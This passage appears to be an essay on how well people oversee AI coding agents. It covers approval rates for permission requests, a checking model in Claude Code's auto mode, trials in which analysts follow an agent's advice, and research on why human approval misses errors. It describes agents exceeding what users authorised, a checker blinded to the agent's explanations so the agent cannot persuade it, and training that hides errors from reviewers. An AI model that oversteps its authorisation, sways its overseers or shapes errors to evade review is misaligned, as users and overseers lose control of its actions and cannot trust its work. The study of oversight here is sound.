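A professional can be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. The engineer may be excellent at spotting a dangerous deletion but no better than a beginner at checking text settings, and feel equally sure about both. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman remained convinced that he could predict how officer candidates would perform even after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments had negligible validity. Confidence often reflects how well the evidence fits together, even when the evidence is weak. Nine passing tests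 that all use the same unaccented names would make the engineer more confident, but they would give her no more evidence than one test does.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is prompt and accurate, and "wicked" if its feedback teaches the wrong lessons. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was infecting the people he examined.

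The engineer could mislead herself in a milder way. Suppose she suspects steps that the agent explains only briefly, although 5% of steps are harmful whether the explanation is brief or detailed. She inspects all 200 steps with brief explanations and finds ten harmful ones. She inspects only 20 of the 200 steps with detailed explanations and finds one. She may conclude that steps with brief explanations are ten times as risky, although she found more harmful ones only because she inspected ten times as many steps.

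The overseer also rarely learns how the steps she approved turned out. If she approves 400 steps and 20 are harmful, her error rate is 5%, but if she hears about only two of them, it appears to be 0.5%. When she refuses a step, she never finds out whether it would have worked. She could work this way for years and gain a lot of confidence but little skill, even if the environment contains good cues.

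Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. This supports the claim that oversight needs predictability in a way the four premises do not, because it concerns how an overseer becomes competent. But it applies to skill learned from experience, and the engineer doesn't need trained intuition to compare every field in two databases or to enforce a rule against deleting anything without a backup.

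The company could also make her environment kinder, for example by choosing 40 of her 400 approvals at random and tracing each one to the end of its run. On average this would reveal two harmful steps, giving a rough estimate that 5% of her approvals were mistakes. Because the choice is random, her suspicions can't distort the estimate.

### How people handle permission requests

Most of the evidence about approvals in real work comes from Claude Code. Until August 2026, when Anthropic began to make an automated check the default on several plans, Claude Code normally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since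 a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% deserved refusal.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out what people miss. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a language model checks each action in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems.

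| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode did alone.

The testers could see the danger in the command itself and didn't have to foresee how the task would end, but even early in a session they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. Visible danger was therefore not enough for good oversight. The refusal rate was about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The testers had no project of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, so an independent replication would be useful.

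Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a language model graded the harm.

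Auto mode caught the same share of commands however long the session lasted. Kahneman and Klein describe an older experiment that shows how much such consistency can matter. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg used 29 clinicians' diagnoses of 861 patients, based on personality tests, to build a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's rules the same way every time. The engineer might also do better if she wrote down her rules for refusing a step and let a program apply them.

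A checking program may have less information than the user about what she wanted. In 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone beyond what its user had authorised, the March version of auto mode missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

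### From approving to interrupting

People approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with experience of around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user, typically about 45 seconds of work.

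This could mean that experienced users have learned when to step in. They may instead interrupt more because they have given up the chance to refuse actions in advance, or because they set harder tasks. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic's figures don't show how many interruptions prevented a mistake, or how many mistakes occurred without an interruption.

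Interrupting also requires the overseer to be watching. A permission request stops the agent until she answers, but an agent that runs freely can delete a database while she is away. If errors grow quickly, she has to check on the agent unprompted, before they become too large to correct.

No controlled study appears to have tested whether people catch more errors by approving each step or by reviewing the finished work. Anthropic's experiment compared people with a program at the same steps, so it doesn't answer this question. The nearest evidence is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of single permission requests. Users seem to engage more with plans, but they may reject one because they have changed their minds or prefer a different style, so rejection rates don't measure how many errors they catch.

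Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in recorded runs. One group of reviewers would approve each step and another would inspect only the finished work, with the same total time for each group. Time matters because a reviewer with an hour has 18 seconds for each of 200 requests, but six minutes for each of ten checkpoints. Researchers would also have to score irreversible errors separately.

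### Asking the agent for reasons

If the engineer can't see why a step matters, she can ask the agent. At step 9 it might mention that some customers' names contain accents, which would let her check a consequence she hadn't seen. But she can also end up adopting the agent's judgement in place of her own. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) found this effect in a randomised trial.

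*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an experiment in which fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, assessing an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin.

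The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they were asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Neither option in this trial was wrong, so following the agent was not a mistake. The analysts might have resisted bad advice more strongly. But if they had followed the agent just as often whether it was right or wrong, their review would have made decisions worse. For example, if an agent picks the right option 80% of the time, a person who follows it in 86% of cases regardless will choose correctly only about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.716).

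KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the trial's researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. When the agent took a side on the final recommendation, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. The result for the four analytical decisions is too large for either limitation to explain, but participants spent an hour on a fictional problem, which may not represent months of work on a real one.

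Anthropic designed auto mode with the same risk in mind. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic also showed the checking model the agent's messages and tool outputs, it got worse at catching actions the user had not authorised. The engineer could similarly form her own view of a step before she reads the agent's reasons for it.

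### Simulations and outside forecasts

Overseers can also predict a step's consequences by simulating it. Fire commanders do this in their heads, and the engineer can do it more reliably on a copy of the database. Sometimes looking up what a command would affect is enough. Auto mode now checks what unsaved code changes exist before a command that could discard them. Grigorev, the engineer who lost his course platform, would have seen the danger in a list of what the command was about to delete.

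When a simulation isn't possible, she could ask a forecaster, and AI has made forecasts much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

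Choosing the right bots still matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether AI models match the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Its human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding of parity and reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and acknowledges that its sample is small.

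These contests use questions with public answers, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The engineer's question is more like "If the agent keeps this text setting, how likely is it that any customer's name will be wrong in thirty days?" To answer it, a forecaster would need access to the customer data and the configuration. Nobody has shown that forecasters who do well on car deliveries also do well on questions like hers. If she heeds a warning and refuses the step, she also never learns whether the warning was right. She can partly solve this by asking for forecasts about practice runs and letting those runs finish.

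When a forecast arrives at step 9, the engineer can observe it at step 9. In that sense premise 2 is true, because she only ever has local signals. But the environment doesn't fix what those signals are, since she can get better ones through a rehearsal, a question or a forecast. She can therefore often reduce the third kind of unpredictability, an overseer's own lack of understanding.

In exchange, she has to trust the forecaster. Suppose the agent overlooks the accent problem in 10% of migrations. If the forecaster also overlooks it 10% of the time, independently of the agent, both will miss it in only 1% of migrations. If the agent and the forecaster are the same underlying model, they may overlook it in the same migrations, and the figure could stay at 10%.

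### When approval stops indicating correctness

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that human approval can be a poor guide to correctness even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. Each generation of agents would help people estimate the chance that the next generation is secretly pursuing its own goals.

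Some of this research is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about an AI's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. Another is combining the evidence from many studies. Ten papers may each suggest that an AI is safe, but if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent results.

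Training on human approval makes this worse, because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 80 contain errors the engineer notices and 20 contain errors she overlooks. She approves 920 steps, and 2.2% of those are harmful. After training removes 76 of the errors she notices, she approves 996 steps, and 2.0% of those are harmful. Her approval rate has risen from 92% to 99.6%, but an approved step is hardly any safer. If training instead removes only 46 of those 76 errors and turns the other 30 into errors she overlooks, she still approves 996 steps, but 5% of them are harmful.

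Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why reviewers may miss an AI's mistakes more often than a person's. An AI may make mistakes no colleague would make, such as giving a test for hidden goals a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. It can also produce more work than anyone has time to read carefully, or use arguments that people cannot follow.

In most fields, later experiments or failures in use expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues, like Wentworth, doubt that alignment research can rely on this, because an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead people to release a dangerous AI before anyone discovers the mistake.

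The argument from Bowkis and colleagues is strongest for research about future AI systems and much weaker for a database migration, where people can compare the old and new databases directly. Even where the argument applies, approval can still help, since a reviewer who catches only some errors improves the work. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking a hard task into parts helps if people can judge each part better than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

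### Research on the overseers themselves

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that researchers have paid far too little attention to the human judgements on which alignment depends. It lists five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and checks that require expertise the reviewer lacks. Evidence from Anthropic's testers suggests that the limits of attention can be severe. Counterfactual reasoning matters because, to rank two actions, a reviewer has to imagine how the run would have gone with the one the agent didn't take.

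Voudouris and colleagues set out a programme of research, so their case depends on what such studies might find. Some of the remedies already exist elsewhere. Airport security software inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans and shows screeners whether they spotted them. A company could similarly plant harmful steps among an agent's proposals. This would give the engineer frequent practice and immediate feedback, but only on the kinds of harm someone thought to plant.

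Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments with tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert cannot. The text setting at step 9 would suit such an experiment. A database specialist would supply the right answer, and researchers would measure how much closer other engineers get to it when they have the agent's reasons, a rehearsal or an outside forecast than when they work alone.
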